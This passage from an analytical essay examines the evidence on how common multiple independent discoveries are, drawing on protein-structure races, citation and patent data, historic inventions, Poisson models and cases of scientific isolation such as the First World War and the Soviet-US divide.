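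One of their examples is the structure of P450cam, a bacterial enzyme, bound to its partner protein. A team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, and a team at the University of California, Irvine, did so in September. But the Irvine team deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, one week before the Leiden team. Irvine's structure became public in June, while Leiden's paper was still under review. The Leiden team then added a note saying that the two teams had found the partner protein in essentially the same position.

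Hill and Stein found 1,611 races of this kind between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in their data, or about 5%. Clancy, citing a 2020 version of the work, reports that 2.9% of the proteins were found by more than one team. The share of proteins is lower than the share of projects partly because each race involves one protein but at least two projects.

These multiples would pass the strict standard for a match and for independence, which few historical cases do. But structural biology is unusual because the protein is already known, so nobody has to think of a new question. Nearly everyone also uses the same technique (x-ray crystallography accounts for 91% of solved proteins), and there is one right answer. The study therefore measures how often teams finish the same well-defined puzzle within a few months of each other. This describes normal science well, but not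 conceptual breakthroughs.

Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%. In the archive's data, it was about 3%. This weakens one of Merton's arguments. Scientists' hurry to publish shows that they expect rivals, but at least in this field, they overestimate the chance of being scooped about ninefold.

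### Papers and citations

Most fields have no archive of unpublished results, so researchers have looked for signs of multiples in published papers. In *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020) studied new vocabulary in a field that applies evolutionary biology to health and disease. They used software to find technical terms in 6,456 papers by picking out those that appear far more often there than in general American English. They then looked for terms that first appeared in the field between 2007 and 2011, did so in more than one paper in the same year, and remained in use every year afterwards.

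Five terms qualified: metabolites, chromatin, triglyceride, epigenome and exome. Twenty-two papers introduced them, which Painter and colleagues counted as 19 independent introductions after grouping papers with authors in common. Estimating a rate requires a broader count, which Clancy provides. Of 3,488 new terms that appeared again in at least one later year, 197 (5.6%) were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. He considers this too high because it includes terms that the same authors used in two of their own papers, and he suggests 2% to 3% instead.

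Even the lower figure doesn't measure multiple discovery in the usual sense. The terms were already in use elsewhere in science, and Painter and colleagues say that the innovation is bringing an idea into this field. The papers that introduced "triglyceride" included one on lung development in rats and one on diet and metabolic problems in Samoa. These researchers had not made the same discovery. At most, they had independently noticed that the same kind of molecule was relevant.

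Michaël Bikard's method comes closer to identifying papers that share a discovery. It looks for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together inside the same parentheses, probably because they regard both as sources for the same finding. Clancy reports that Bikard found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The paired papers have similar texts and were published around the same time, often back to back, which is one way editors acknowledge a shared discovery.

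PubMed contained about 29.3 million papers, so the pairs amount to less than 0.04% of the total. However, the method can only detect a pair if both papers have at least five citations and at least three papers that cite them together are available in full text. Nobody knows how many papers could have met these conditions. The rate would be about 0.4% if one in ten could, and about 4% if one in a hundred could. The method also misses cases where one discoverer received nearly all the citations.

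Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, used the whole citation network instead of individual parenthetical citations. Their model gives each paper two positions in an abstract space, one based on the earlier work it builds on and the other based on the later work that builds on it. The model learns these positions by following random chains of citations. If two papers report the same discovery, later researchers should use them in the same way, so their second positions should be almost the same.

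Kim and colleagues applied this method to 332,518 papers from the journals of the American Physical Society. They selected pairs that were each other's closest match and came out in the same year, which gave 18,417 candidate pairs. Checking them all by hand was impractical, so they checked the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. Sixty-four of these belonged to a simultaneous discovery, but in 30 cases the same authors had spread one finding across several papers. The other 34 were independent, and were identified from the authors' acknowledgements of the parallel work.

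If the same proportion held for all the candidates, about 5% of the physics papers would be independent multiples. But nobody has checked the less-cited pairs, and they could easily contain fewer true matches.

The study does show that multiples can disappear from data on breakthroughs. A common measure called the disruption index gives a paper a high score if later papers cite it without also citing the older work it relied on. If two teams make the same discovery and one cites the other, the index treats the cited paper as older work, so later papers that cite both lower the citing paper's score. In November 1974, two teams announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, in papers that cited each other. One of the papers ranked near the very bottom for disruption, but would have ranked in the top 1% without those mutual citations. The ten papers for which the index and the new measure disagreed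 most all involved simultaneous discoveries, including some that one group had split across papers. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, also use large-scale citation data to look for multiples.

### Patents and inventions

Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply. When two parties claimed the same invention, the patent office could open a proceeding called an interference to decide who had it first. Clancy cites a dataset of all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. He compares that count with about 6.3 million successful applications from 1996 to 2012, using earlier years because a decision usually took a few years. Even if every decision involved a true multiple, the rate would be only 0.02%.

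An interference requires a formal dispute, so it captures only a narrow class of overlaps, and a broader measure gives a very different answer. Clancy also reports a study by Christopher Cotropia and David Schwartz of 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Examiners cited about 14% of them as grounds for rejecting another application, filed between 2008 and 2017, because it wasn't new. The 14% figure probably overstates reinvention, because applicants often start with broad claims and narrow them when an examiner objects, and some may have been adapting a patent they knew about. Using data on how many rejected applications eventually fail, Clancy estimates that people reinvented at most about 8% of the patents, but he doesn't put much weight on that estimate.

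These counts cover all patents, most of which have little influence. Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, studied only important ones. He took Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which is limited to inventions with a profound and lasting effect on history, and kept the roughly 190 that date from 1800 to 1970. He then searched the history of each one for three kinds of parallel work:

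- Someone else described the same basic idea, with a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent on a kind of transistor in 1926, more than 20 years before Bell Labs made one, although he almost certainly could not have built it with the materials of the time.
- Someone else made a serious attempt. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia using high pressure and a metal catalyst, the approach with which Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch later succeeded.
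- Someone else succeeded or came close. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each built a jet engine in the 1930s, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce each patented an integrated circuit in 1959.

Potter found parallel work of some kind for 105 inventions, about 55% of the sample, and parallel successes or near-successes for 72, about 38%. Neither share varied clearly between kinds of invention, and the share with parallel work of any kind stayed fairly steady over the period.

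Potter tried to exclude copies. For example, he didn't count Thomas Hancock as an independent inventor of vulcanized rubber, because Hancock apparently started by taking apart a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But where the historical literature described two efforts as independent, Potter generally accepted this without further checking, and he did not exclude inventors merely because they might have heard of each other's work. His 38% is therefore based on a somewhat looser standard of independence than the one calculus and natural selection meet. He was also unsure whether Elisha Gray's telephone was a description or a serious attempt, so careful readers could reach slightly different totals.

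### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates range from 0.02% to more than 50%:

| Source | What counts as a multiple | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patent interferences | A formal dispute over who invented first | 0.02% of patents |
| Bikard | Two papers that later authors cite together | Under 0.04% of all PubMed papers |
| Hagstrom | Another researcher published first | About 2.5% of projects |
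| Hill and Stein | Two teams deposited the same structure before either became public | 5% of projects, 2.9% of proteins |
| Painter and colleagues' field, as Clancy counts it | Several papers introduced a term in the same year | 5.6% of new terms |
| Patent rejections | An examiner cited the patent against a later application | 14% of patents |
| Potter | Parallel successes or near-successes | About 38% of historic inventions |
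| Potter | Any plausible parallel description, attempt or success | About 55% of historic inventions |

Much of the variation comes from differing definitions. The two patent measures come from the same office, yet one is 700 times the other. An interference requires two parties to claim the same invention at about the same time, whereas a rejection can involve a partial overlap with a patent that is many years old. The protein study counts only teams that finished within a few months of each other, while Potter sets no time limit.

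Importance explains another part of the difference between the estimates. Nearly all the counts that give low rates include many routine results, while Potter's sample consists entirely of inventions that changed history. If important discoveries attract more people, they should have a higher rate of multiples. In that case, we should use Potter's figure for premise 1, which is about major discoveries, rather than the rate for patents in general.

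But Potter's sample may also be biased by retrospective selection, because historians look hardest for the forgotten inventors of famous devices. Potter acknowledges that he couldn't easily check less prominent inventions in the same way, because hardly anyone has written about them. An unknown share of the difference between 38% and 3% therefore reflects how thoroughly people have searched.

Estimated rates of multiple discovery can be even higher when an author chooses cases because they were reinvented. *Re-inventing Willis* tabulates rediscoveries in a small area of mathematical modelling. One model, the branching process, describes how a population grows or dies out when each member leaves a random number of descendants. The table lists discoveries of it in the 1840s and the 1870s, and several more in the first half of the twentieth century. Almost everything in the table appears to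 have been rediscovered at least twice, but because the table summarizes reinventions, it can't be used to estimate how often mathematical ideas in general are reinvented.

Other biases make multiples look rarer than they are. Researchers often abandon or change a project when someone else publishes first, as Merton described. Hill and Stein could follow some of these cases because the archive records when a team collected its data. Teams that lost the race after collecting data but before depositing a structure took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that had already deposited when they lost. The teams that had not yet deposited also tended to add more structures and to write more about what the protein does. By the time they published, their papers no longer looked like the same discovery, so a count based on published papers would probably miss them.

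Patents provide similar evidence. Before 2000, the US patent office kept applications secret until it granted a patent. That year it began publishing most of them 18 months after filing. According to a study that Clancy cites, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones then fell by 5% to 15%. Some inventors apparently dropped or redirected their work once they could see what others had done. Etiquette can hide multiples too. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, writes that mathematicians tactfully overlook simultaneous discoveries because they consider priority disputes to be in poor taste.

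Contact between inventors has the opposite effect, since it leads to similar work that looks independent but isn't. In *The determinants of parallel invention*, Kang and Bekkers (2022) studied the engineers who develop standards for mobile phone networks. These engineers' meetings kept detailed attendance records, and their companies patented almost everything they invented, so Kang and Bekkers could compare the two. Inventors from different firms who had attended the same meeting were up to about five times as likely to produce similar inventions afterwards. Two similar patents from rival companies may therefore reflect a conversation at a meeting.

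These biases don't cancel out neatly, so averaging the estimates would be a mistake. The evidence supports a rate of a few percent for two teams completing the same ordinary, well-defined project at nearly the same time. The rate is probably several times higher for famous inventions, but only Potter's figures in the table apply to them, and those figures depend on generous definitions and unusually well-documented cases.

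### Important problems attract more teams

The best evidence that importance raises the rate of multiples comes from structural biology, because researchers there can measure a protein's importance before anyone solves its structure. This removes the main source of retrospective selection. Hill and Stein built a statistical model that predicts a structure's citations from facts available to any scientist beforehand, such as how many papers already discuss the protein and whether it occurs in humans. They then compared these predictions with the number of teams working on each protein.

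Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted considerably more teams. Clancy reports that the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many deposits as the median group. Hill and Stein, in *Race to the Bottom*, explain this with a model in which scientists choose projects partly by how much credit they can earn. Projects with the greatest scientific potential attract the most entrants, who rush to avoid being scooped and do lower-quality work as a result.

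Other findings are consistent with this. In the protein data, papers on structures found by more than one team averaged 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for structures found by only one. Hagstrom found that scientists with more citations were more likely to have been scooped, even after he accounted for how many papers they had published. Cotropia and Schwartz found that examiners were more likely to cite a patent against a later application if the patent was valuable, as measured by its citations, whether its owner paid to renew it, and whether it ended up in court. These results are weaker than the protein evidence because they measure importance afterwards. A widely known patent, for instance, might attract both more citations and more imitators.

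The link to importance supports premise 1 by giving a reason why major discoveries would be multiples more often than minor ones. But it complicates premise 2, that such discoveries were within reach of many people, because a higher rate of multiples could mean either that the problem was easier for each team or that more teams tried to solve it.

A simple calculation shows how much the number of teams matters. Suppose several teams work on a problem without contact, and each has the same chance of solving it before any of them publishes. Among the problems that at least one team solves, the share that two or more teams solve is:

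| Teams | Chance of success for each team | Share of solved problems that are multiples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 3% |
| 50 | 5% | 78% |
| 10 | 10% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 42% |

In the first two rows the problem is equally hard for each team, but the share of multiples rises from 3% to 78% because 48 more teams are trying. The last two rows have nearly the same share of multiples, close to Potter's 38%, even though a typical team had a one in ten chance of success in one case and a one in a thousand chance in the other. The share of multiples, like the number of discoverers, therefore can't show how much selection a breakthrough took.

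Premise 2 is therefore safer as a claim about research communities than about individual researchers. When many people work on a problem they know is important, there is a good chance that more than one of them will solve it. It doesn't follow that a randomly chosen member would have solved it.

The same calculation weakens the case against premise 2. If only one or two teams ever work on most ordinary problems, nearly all ordinary discoveries will be singletons even if many other researchers could have made them. The low rates of multiples among papers and patents therefore don't show that those discoveries were beyond other researchers.

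Discoveries whose importance nobody recognized in advance are the hardest to judge. Clancy thinks they are the most likely to be missed, because few people look for them and the work could easily stop if one researcher gave up. He believes science has many backup discoverers for its main ideas, but not for details or surprises. Potter is less worried because the overall rate of multiples on his list is high, even though the list includes both inventions that people knew they needed, such as a lamp that would not ignite gas in coal mines, and discoveries that became important only later, such as electrical induction. But he calls this weak evidence, because he did not calculate the rate separately for the two groups. If the first group had a very high rate and the second a low one, the average could still be 55%. He considered separating them but thought it would be very difficult to decide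 which inventions people had recognized as important beforehand.

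## Checking the counts against chance

Multiples would occur even if discovery were largely luck. When enough people work on a problem, two of them will sometimes solve it at about the same time, much as two people in a large lottery sometimes pick the same numbers. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a way to calculate how many multiples luck alone would produce, and Simonton developed it in the late 1970s.

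### The Poisson model

Price compared researchers to blindfolded people reaching for apples on a tree. Some apples are reached by one person, some by two or more, and some by no one, although all hang equally low.

Suppose n people look for an idea independently, and each has the same small chance p of finding it. On average, m = np people will find it. If n is large and p is small, the number of people who succeed follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that exactly k people find the idea is:

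P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The chance that nobody finds the idea is e^(−m). The chance is m × e^(−m) for exactly one person, m²/2 × e^(−m) for exactly two, and m³/6 × e^(−m) for exactly three.

The lists of multiples leave out ideas with one discoverer or none, so they don't give m directly. Dividing the formula for three discoverers by the formula for two cancels the unknown total number of ideas and leaves m/3. Of Merton's 264 cases, 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three, a ratio of 0.285, so m is about 0.855. At that value, 15.5% of ideas should have exactly two discoverers, so 179 such cases imply a pool of about 1,150 ideas. The table compares the predictions for this m with Merton's counts and with the predictions for m = 1, the round value Price used.

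| Discoverers per idea | Merton's cases | Prediction, m = 0.855 | Prediction, m = 1 and 1,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not recorded | 490 | 368 |
| One | Not recorded | 419 | 368 |
| Two | 179 | 179 | 184 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 61 |
| Four | 17 | 11 | 15 |
| Five | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Six or more | 11 | Under 1 | 1 |

Every idea in this model is equally easy to find. Even so, at m = 0.855 about 43% of the ideas have no discoverer, 36% have one and only 21% have two or more. Singletons outnumber multiples by 419 to 243, and would outnumber them at any m below about 1.26. A large number of singletons is therefore no evidence that those discoveries were out of other people's reach. Because chance produces singletons along with multiples, singletons also don't need the special explanation Merton wanted for them, which Whitty points out was meant to be sociological.

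The same calculation weakens the idea that discoveries are inevitable. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own papers, Simonton concludes from his 1978 study that discoveries are not probable enough "to avoid a large proportion of total failures", and that scientific advance is therefore largely indeterminate. At m = 0.855, the chance that at least one person finds a given idea is 1 − e^(−m), or 57%. This covers only one round of attempts, before news of a discovery spreads and other people stop looking, so someone may still find the missed ideas later.

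In 1963 Merton was more careful about inevitability than his reputation suggests. He wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions", because historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed. He also worried about funding agencies that wanted to eliminate "wasteful duplication" by supporting only one or two teams per problem. In the model, halving the number of people working on each idea lowers m to 0.43 and the chance that somebody finds it from 57% to 35%. Doubling the number raises the chance to 82%.

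Raising the chance to 95% would take an m of 3, or about three and a half times as many people. About 84% of the ideas found would then be multiples. No estimate of how common multiples are comes close to that share. Even Potter's most generous figure for historic inventions, 55%, corresponds to an m of about 1.4, at which people would miss roughly a quarter of the ideas.

### Too many large groups

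The model fits worst for discoveries with many discoverers. Merton's list has 34 cases with four or more, and the model predicts 13. Each pair of neighbouring rows in the table also gives an estimate of m, and these estimates would roughly agree if the model were right. Instead, they rise from 0.855 for twos and threes to 1.33 for threes and fours, 1.76 for fours and fives, and 8 for fives and sixes, though the last estimate rests on only 14 cases. The ideas with many discoverers seem to have had a higher m from the start.

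Simonton nevertheless found that a Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. There is no contradiction, because this is a weak test. Cases with two or three discoverers make up 87% of Merton's list, so almost any curve that fits those two counts will account for most of the variation.

Part of the surplus may come from how people compiled the lists. Famous discoveries get extra scrutiny, and a loose description, as with energy conservation, lets more people count as discoverers. Simonton thinks the record misses many multiples, particularly those with few discoverers. If half the cases with two discoverers were missing from Merton's list, m would be only 0.43. In that case, nobody would have found 65% of the ideas, and singletons would outnumber multiples by about four to one.

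The surplus may also be real, because some ideas attract far more people than others. Suppose m follows an exponential distribution across ideas, so that many get little attention and a few get a great deal. The expected number of ideas then falls by the same factor with each additional discoverer. Merton's counts of ideas with two and three discoverers give a factor of 0.285. This raises the prediction for four or more discoverers from 13 to 20, which is closer to the observed 34 but still too low.

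The bigger change is among the ideas that the lists leave out. The number with one discoverer rises from about 420 to 630, and the number with none rises from 490 to about 2,200, or 72% of the total. So two models can give exactly the same counts of ideas with two and three discoverers, yet differ more than fourfold in the number with none.

### Chance, ripe conditions and genius

In a 1979 study of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, Simonton tested whether multiples occur because conditions were ripe for the ideas, because geniuses are drawn to the same great problems, or by chance. His four tests examined the distribution of multiples, overall and within each discipline, and whether eminent scientists took part in more multiples and were more often first. Simonton reports that chance fit the record best, followed by ripe conditions, and he combined features of all three explanations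 in a single probabilistic account.

The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner challenged the chance explanation in two 1983 papers that emphasized communication. Once researchers hear that someone has made a discovery, they have little reason to make it again, so the chance of a further discovery doesn't stay constant as the Poisson model assumes. Simonton replied with an analysis of their model in *Multiples, Poisson distributions, and chance* (1986).

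Communication of this kind clearly happens, as with the structural biologists who changed their projects after losing a race. By itself, though, it would make large groups rarer than the Poisson model predicts, whereas Merton's list has more of them than predicted. The list may reflect both effects, with news discouraging latecomers on most problems while a few problems attract crowds.

Computer simulations from 1986 suggest that the lists of multiples could not have settled the argument. All six versions started from the same chance mechanism, and later ones added features such as ideas running out, researchers hearing about each other's successes and failures, and some ideas being easier than others. Every version gave the same distribution of multiples by number of discoverers. The versions differed in how many ideas went undiscovered, but historians have no record of those ideas.

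The Poisson model is compatible with the theory of ripe conditions. It starts with a pool of ideas that people can already find and doesn't explain how those ideas got there. Someone who thinks earlier steps bring a discovery within reach can accept the calculation and add that those steps filled the pool. On this view, ripe conditions make an idea available, and who finds it, if anyone, is a matter of chance.

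Genius is also harder to rule out than the good fit suggests. The calculation assumed that everybody has the same chance of success, but the Poisson formula works about equally well for people of very different ability, as long as each person's chance is small. In that case, m is the sum of the individual chances. For example, 1,000 ordinary researchers with a one in 10,000 chance each would contribute 0.1 to m, and 15 outstanding ones with a 5% chance each would contribute 0.75, for a total of 0.85. The 15 outstanding researchers would make nearly 90% of the discoveries, yet the whole group would produce almost exactly the numbers in the table's third column, as would 850 equally able researchers with a one in 1,000 chance each.

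This matters for premise 3 of the argument from history, that each step needed only modest selection. In the group of equals, the discovery takes about 10 bits of selection relative to any member. In the unequal group, it takes about 13 bits relative to the ordinary researchers and a little over 4 bits relative to the outstanding ones.

### Breakthroughs that displace the same paper

Li and colleagues tried to get past the small, hand-collected lists by finding multiples automatically in more than 40 million journal articles. They started from the disruption index. To calculate it for a paper, they sort later papers into those that cite only the paper itself (N_i), those that cite both the paper and something in its reference list (N_j), and those that cite only the references (N_k). The index is:

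D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

If 240 later papers cite only the paper, 60 cite it together with its references, and 200 cite only the references, D is 180/500, or 0.36.

Li and colleagues argue that D mostly measures how far a paper has replaced its most-cited reference, as light bulbs replaced candles. Citations are very unequal, and the top reference typically has about 40% of all the citations that a paper's references receive, so they approximate D as d / (1 + 2.5R). Here d is (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j), and R is the number of citations to the top reference divided by the number of citations to the paper. A paper with d = 0.6 scores about 0.17 if it is cited as often as its top reference, and 0.4 if it is cited five times as often.

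They then reasoned that several papers displacing the same reference are a multiple. They selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, and matched each to its most-cited reference to find "siblings" that share one. They compared distributions using 624 multiple breakthroughs from this period, which they identified with the large language model Llama 3.1.

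Their evidence that displacement happens within a single research problem is weak. Among the top 2% of papers by D, 62% share a field label with their most-cited reference, compared with the 1.5% expected if fields were assigned at random. But scientists mostly cite work in their own field, whatever the quality of their paper, so the same figure for ordinary papers would be a better comparison than chance. The labels are also very broad, with only 292 for all of science, and "molecular biology" covers thousands of separate problems.

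One group in their case studies looks like a real multiple discovery. In 1936 and 1937, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each showed that no general procedure can determine whether any given statement of logic is valid, and Li and colleagues treat both as having displaced an earlier paper by Kurt Gödel. But elsewhere in the article, they use Church as the example of an author whom Turing displaced. Church can't easily be both Turing's co-discoverer and his displaced predecessor.

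The other main example is the structure of DNA. James Watson and Francis Crick's paper displaced a proposal by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey, who had wrongly given the molecule three strands. Li and colleagues write that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling independently proposed the double helix, but the case would probably not pass a strict test of independence. Watson and Crick had seen unpublished x-ray results from Franklin's work, and Franklin and Gosling's paper, published alongside theirs, refers to their model.

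More often, the trouble is that papers can share a reference without making the same discovery. The most-cited reference in the 1995 paper that announced a planet orbiting a sun-like star is a 1991 survey of how often such stars have companion stars. A better survey might also displace the 1991 one, which would make it a sibling of the planet paper even though it reported no planet. Similarly, the most-cited reference in the 1975 paper on making unlimited quantities of a single antibody is a method for counting the cells that produce antibodies. Someone who invented a better way to count those cells wouldn't have made the same discovery.

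Li and colleagues argue that each displacing paper is functionally equivalent to the reference it displaced, so all the papers that displaced the same reference are equivalent to each other. The first step fails for DNA, because a wrong structure can't do the job of the right one. The second step can fail too, because two things can replace a third for different purposes. For example, light bulbs can replace candles for lighting a room and sparklers can replace them on a birthday cake, but sparklers can't replace light bulbs for lighting a room.

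The method misses multiples as well. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, was among the ten breakthroughs scientists nominated most often in a survey Li and colleagues reused, but its D is 0.03, far below their cutoff. The method can also miss rival teams that cite each other, as with the J/ψ meson.

### What a long tail can show

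Li and colleagues plotted the number of discoverers per breakthrough and found far more breakthroughs with many discoverers than any Poisson curve predicts. The same pattern appeared in Merton's list, in Simonton's 1,434 cases and in 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank, where they counted proteins as the same if their similarity score was above 50%. A power law fits all four datasets. Under a power law, the number of cases falls by a fixed factor each time the number of discoverers doubles, so very large groups remain possible.

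This part of the work is convincing. Merton's counts show the same surplus, and the protein cases don't depend on historians' memories. The simple Poisson model, with one value of m for every idea, is wrong.

Li and colleagues go further and conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. In their view, funding and infrastructure affect how and when a breakthrough happens, but not whether it does. The long tail doesn't support this. Inevitability depends on how many available ideas nobody finds, and a power law can't be used to estimate that number because its formula has no finite value at zero discoverers. The four datasets don't supply the number either, since they include only breakthroughs that someone made.

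They also don't report how many of their 12,564 papers had no sibling. They would need that figure to show that breakthroughs are usually multiple. If their 624 multiples are groups drawn from that sample, the multiples include at least 1,248 papers, about a tenth of the total. The true share could be much higher.

Unequal attention would explain a long tail even if no discovery were inevitable. Structural biologists, for example, give very uneven attention to different proteins, which would produce large groups of discoverers on a few problems and one or none on the rest. Interest can also grow when one team's early progress persuades others to join. Li and colleagues state in a caption that multiple discoveries "are not independent", and if so, a group of ten discoverers is weaker evidence than ten separate attempts would be.

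If ideas differ in how much attention they get, their discovery is not equally inevitable. An idea popular enough to have four discoverers on average has a 98% chance of being found by at least one person in a round of attempts. An idea that averages 0.1 discoverers has a chance of about 10%, though the two could be equally easy for anyone who chose to work on them.

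## Estimating how long a missed discovery would have waited

The argument from history holds only if breakthroughs would have arrived reasonably soon without the people who made them. Counts of multiples can't show this directly, because once somebody publishes a discovery, others stop looking for it. But researchers can estimate the delay from the discovery rate. They can also look at cases where news of a discovery failed to spread, and at discoveries that came long after they became possible.

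### The discovery-rate calculation

Clancy starts from the 2% to 3% chance that a rival finishes a project first, which comes from surveys of scientists and counts of duplicate results. Suppose a project takes a year and the researcher drops it. If other people still have a 2% to 3% chance of publishing the idea each year, the chance that nobody does so in a given year is 97% to 98%. The chance that nobody does so for 20 years in a row is:

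0.97^20 = 0.54, or 0.98^20 = 0.67.

If the chance that someone finds the idea is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that it is still undiscovered after 20 years is 54% to 67%. If a project takes two years instead of one, the 2% to 3% applies to each two-year period, and the chance that the idea is still undiscovered rises to between 74% and 82%. Clancy expects important ideas to have higher rates of discovery because more people pursue them. At his illustrative rate of 10% a year, the chance that nobody finds the idea in 20 years is only 12%. Nobody has measured the actual rate for important ideas.

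The table extends the calculation to other rates. The 0.8% rate comes from Clancy's estimate that people reinvent at most 8% of patents over a decade. The last two rows drop his assumption that the rate stays constant.

| Discovery rate | Still missing after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.8% a year | 92% | 85% | 67% |
| 2% a year | 82% | 67% | 36% |
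| 3% a year | 74% | 54% | 22% |
| 10% a year | 35% | 12% | Under 1% |
| 2% in the first year, rising by one percentage point a year | 51% | 8% | Under 1% |
| 2% in the first year, falling by a tenth of its value each year | 88% | 84% | 82% |

Clancy points out that the rate could rise or fall. It might rise as other people fill in the surrounding knowledge, which is what the argument from history assumes about earlier steps. If the rate starts at 2% and gains a percentage point a year, the chance of a 20-year gap is 8%, compared with 67% at a constant 2%. The rate might also fall as researchers turn to other topics and fewer people work near the missing idea. If it starts at 2% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, there is an 82% chance that nobody ever finds the idea.

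The estimate also depends on the assumption that all ideas are equally likely to be found. Suppose that out of 100 ideas, 90 minor ones each have a 1.7% chance of being found per year and ten important ones each have a 10% chance, for an average of about 2.5%. After 20 years, about 65 ideas would still be missing, but only about one of them would be important. Applying the average rate to every idea would predict that six important ones were still missing.

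The chance of being scooped is also an imperfect substitute for the discovery rate. Scientists often avoid a problem when they know somebody else is close to solving it. If that person had never worked on it, one of the others might have taken it up, so the true rate would be higher. But the surveys only cover ideas that at least one researcher had thought of and considered worth pursuing. They leave out ideas that hardly anyone would think of, which probably have lower rates.

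### Communities cut off from each other

If two groups of scientists stop communicating, each group's work shows roughly what would have happened without the other. The First World War divided scientists in this way. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018, *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*) used entry stamps at Harvard's library to measure how late foreign journals arrived. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war and about 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted German and Austrian colleagues until 1926.

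The share of each side's citations that went to recent work from the other then fell by about 85%. Citations to the other side's prewar work didn't fall disproportionately, so the scientists were probably unaware of the newer research rather than refusing to cite it. Iaria and colleagues also used software to compare paper titles and found that the two sides' research became less alike after 1914. If most discoveries had been due at that moment, both sides should have kept producing similar work.

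The separation also reduced what scientists achieved. American biochemists had relied heavily on leading research from abroad, while American biologists had relied mostly on research done at home. After 1914 the number of papers biochemists published each year fell by about 30% relative to biologists. Scientists who depended on leading research from the other camp also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations. Iaria and colleagues tried to rule out other effects of the war, for example by leaving out chemists, many of whom were developing weapons. If researchers at home could quickly have made the discoveries they were no longer hearing about, the loss should have been small. But the study measures productivity and doesn't trace how long each side took to catch up on individual discoveries.

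Soviet and American mathematicians were separated for much longer. In 1936 the Soviet press attacked the mathematician Nikolai Luzin, partly for saving his best results for foreign journals, and his colleagues began publishing almost entirely in Russian. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, show that the two groups came to concentrate on different fields. In the late 1980s, for every American paper in the same field, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations but only 0.06 on statistics.

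Borjas and Doran trace much of this to individuals. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that attracted talented students such as Vladimir Arnold, and American mathematicians did much less in the fields the two men developed. John Milnor and Raoul Bott did the same in the United States for the study of manifolds, which are higher-dimensional versions of curves and surfaces, and Borjas and Doran write that Soviet mathematicians never replicated that work. When travel became easier, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet visitor about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He had already asked everyone in America who might have known the answer, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

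Other discoveries crossed the divide quickly or appeared on both sides. In January 1962 NASA announced that a satellite launched the previous August had found a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had detected it in 1959, and English translations of the Soviet reports had been available since 1960, but the Americans had apparently missed them. The wait was about two years because both countries were sending instruments into space, and either would detect the belt as soon as its instruments flew far enough. In Whitty's example from computer science, Stephen Cook proved in Toronto in 1971 that a fast method for solving a particular logic puzzle would give a fast method for every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Leonid Levin found a roughly equivalent result in Moscow at about the same time.

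Nobody has counted how many discoveries fall into each group. Taken literally, Clancy's 2% to 3% implies that two fully isolated communities would not know most of each other's ideas. If so, the end of the Soviet Union should have led to a burst of new mathematics in America. Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians cited Soviet papers about three times as often afterwards, but found no evidence that Soviet mathematicians greatly enlarged the total output of mathematics. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the border earlier, or that both sides may have discovered them independently. The number of university posts and journal pages, which did not grow when the Soviet mathematicians arrived, may also have limited output. As a better test, Clancy proposes checking how many of the 100 most-cited Soviet papers that never reached the West had an American counterpart.

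The Bernoulli numbers come from communities that were even further apart. They appear in formulas for adding up powers of whole numbers:

1 + 2 + … + n = n²/2 + n/2

1² + 2² + … + n² = n³/3 + n²/2 + n/6

1⁴ + 2⁴ + … + n⁴ = n⁵/5 + n⁴/2 + n³/3 − n/30

The last coefficients, 1/2, 1/6 and −1/30, look unrelated but belong to a single sequence that generates all the other coefficients, so anyone who knows it can write down the formula for any power. Takakazu Seki's account of the sequence appeared in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli's in Switzerland in 1713, both posthumously. Whitty cites a study that considered possible contact between the two cultures and concluded that the discoveries were independent. The study also describes the numbers as too specific to have followed inevitably from a general trend in mathematics.

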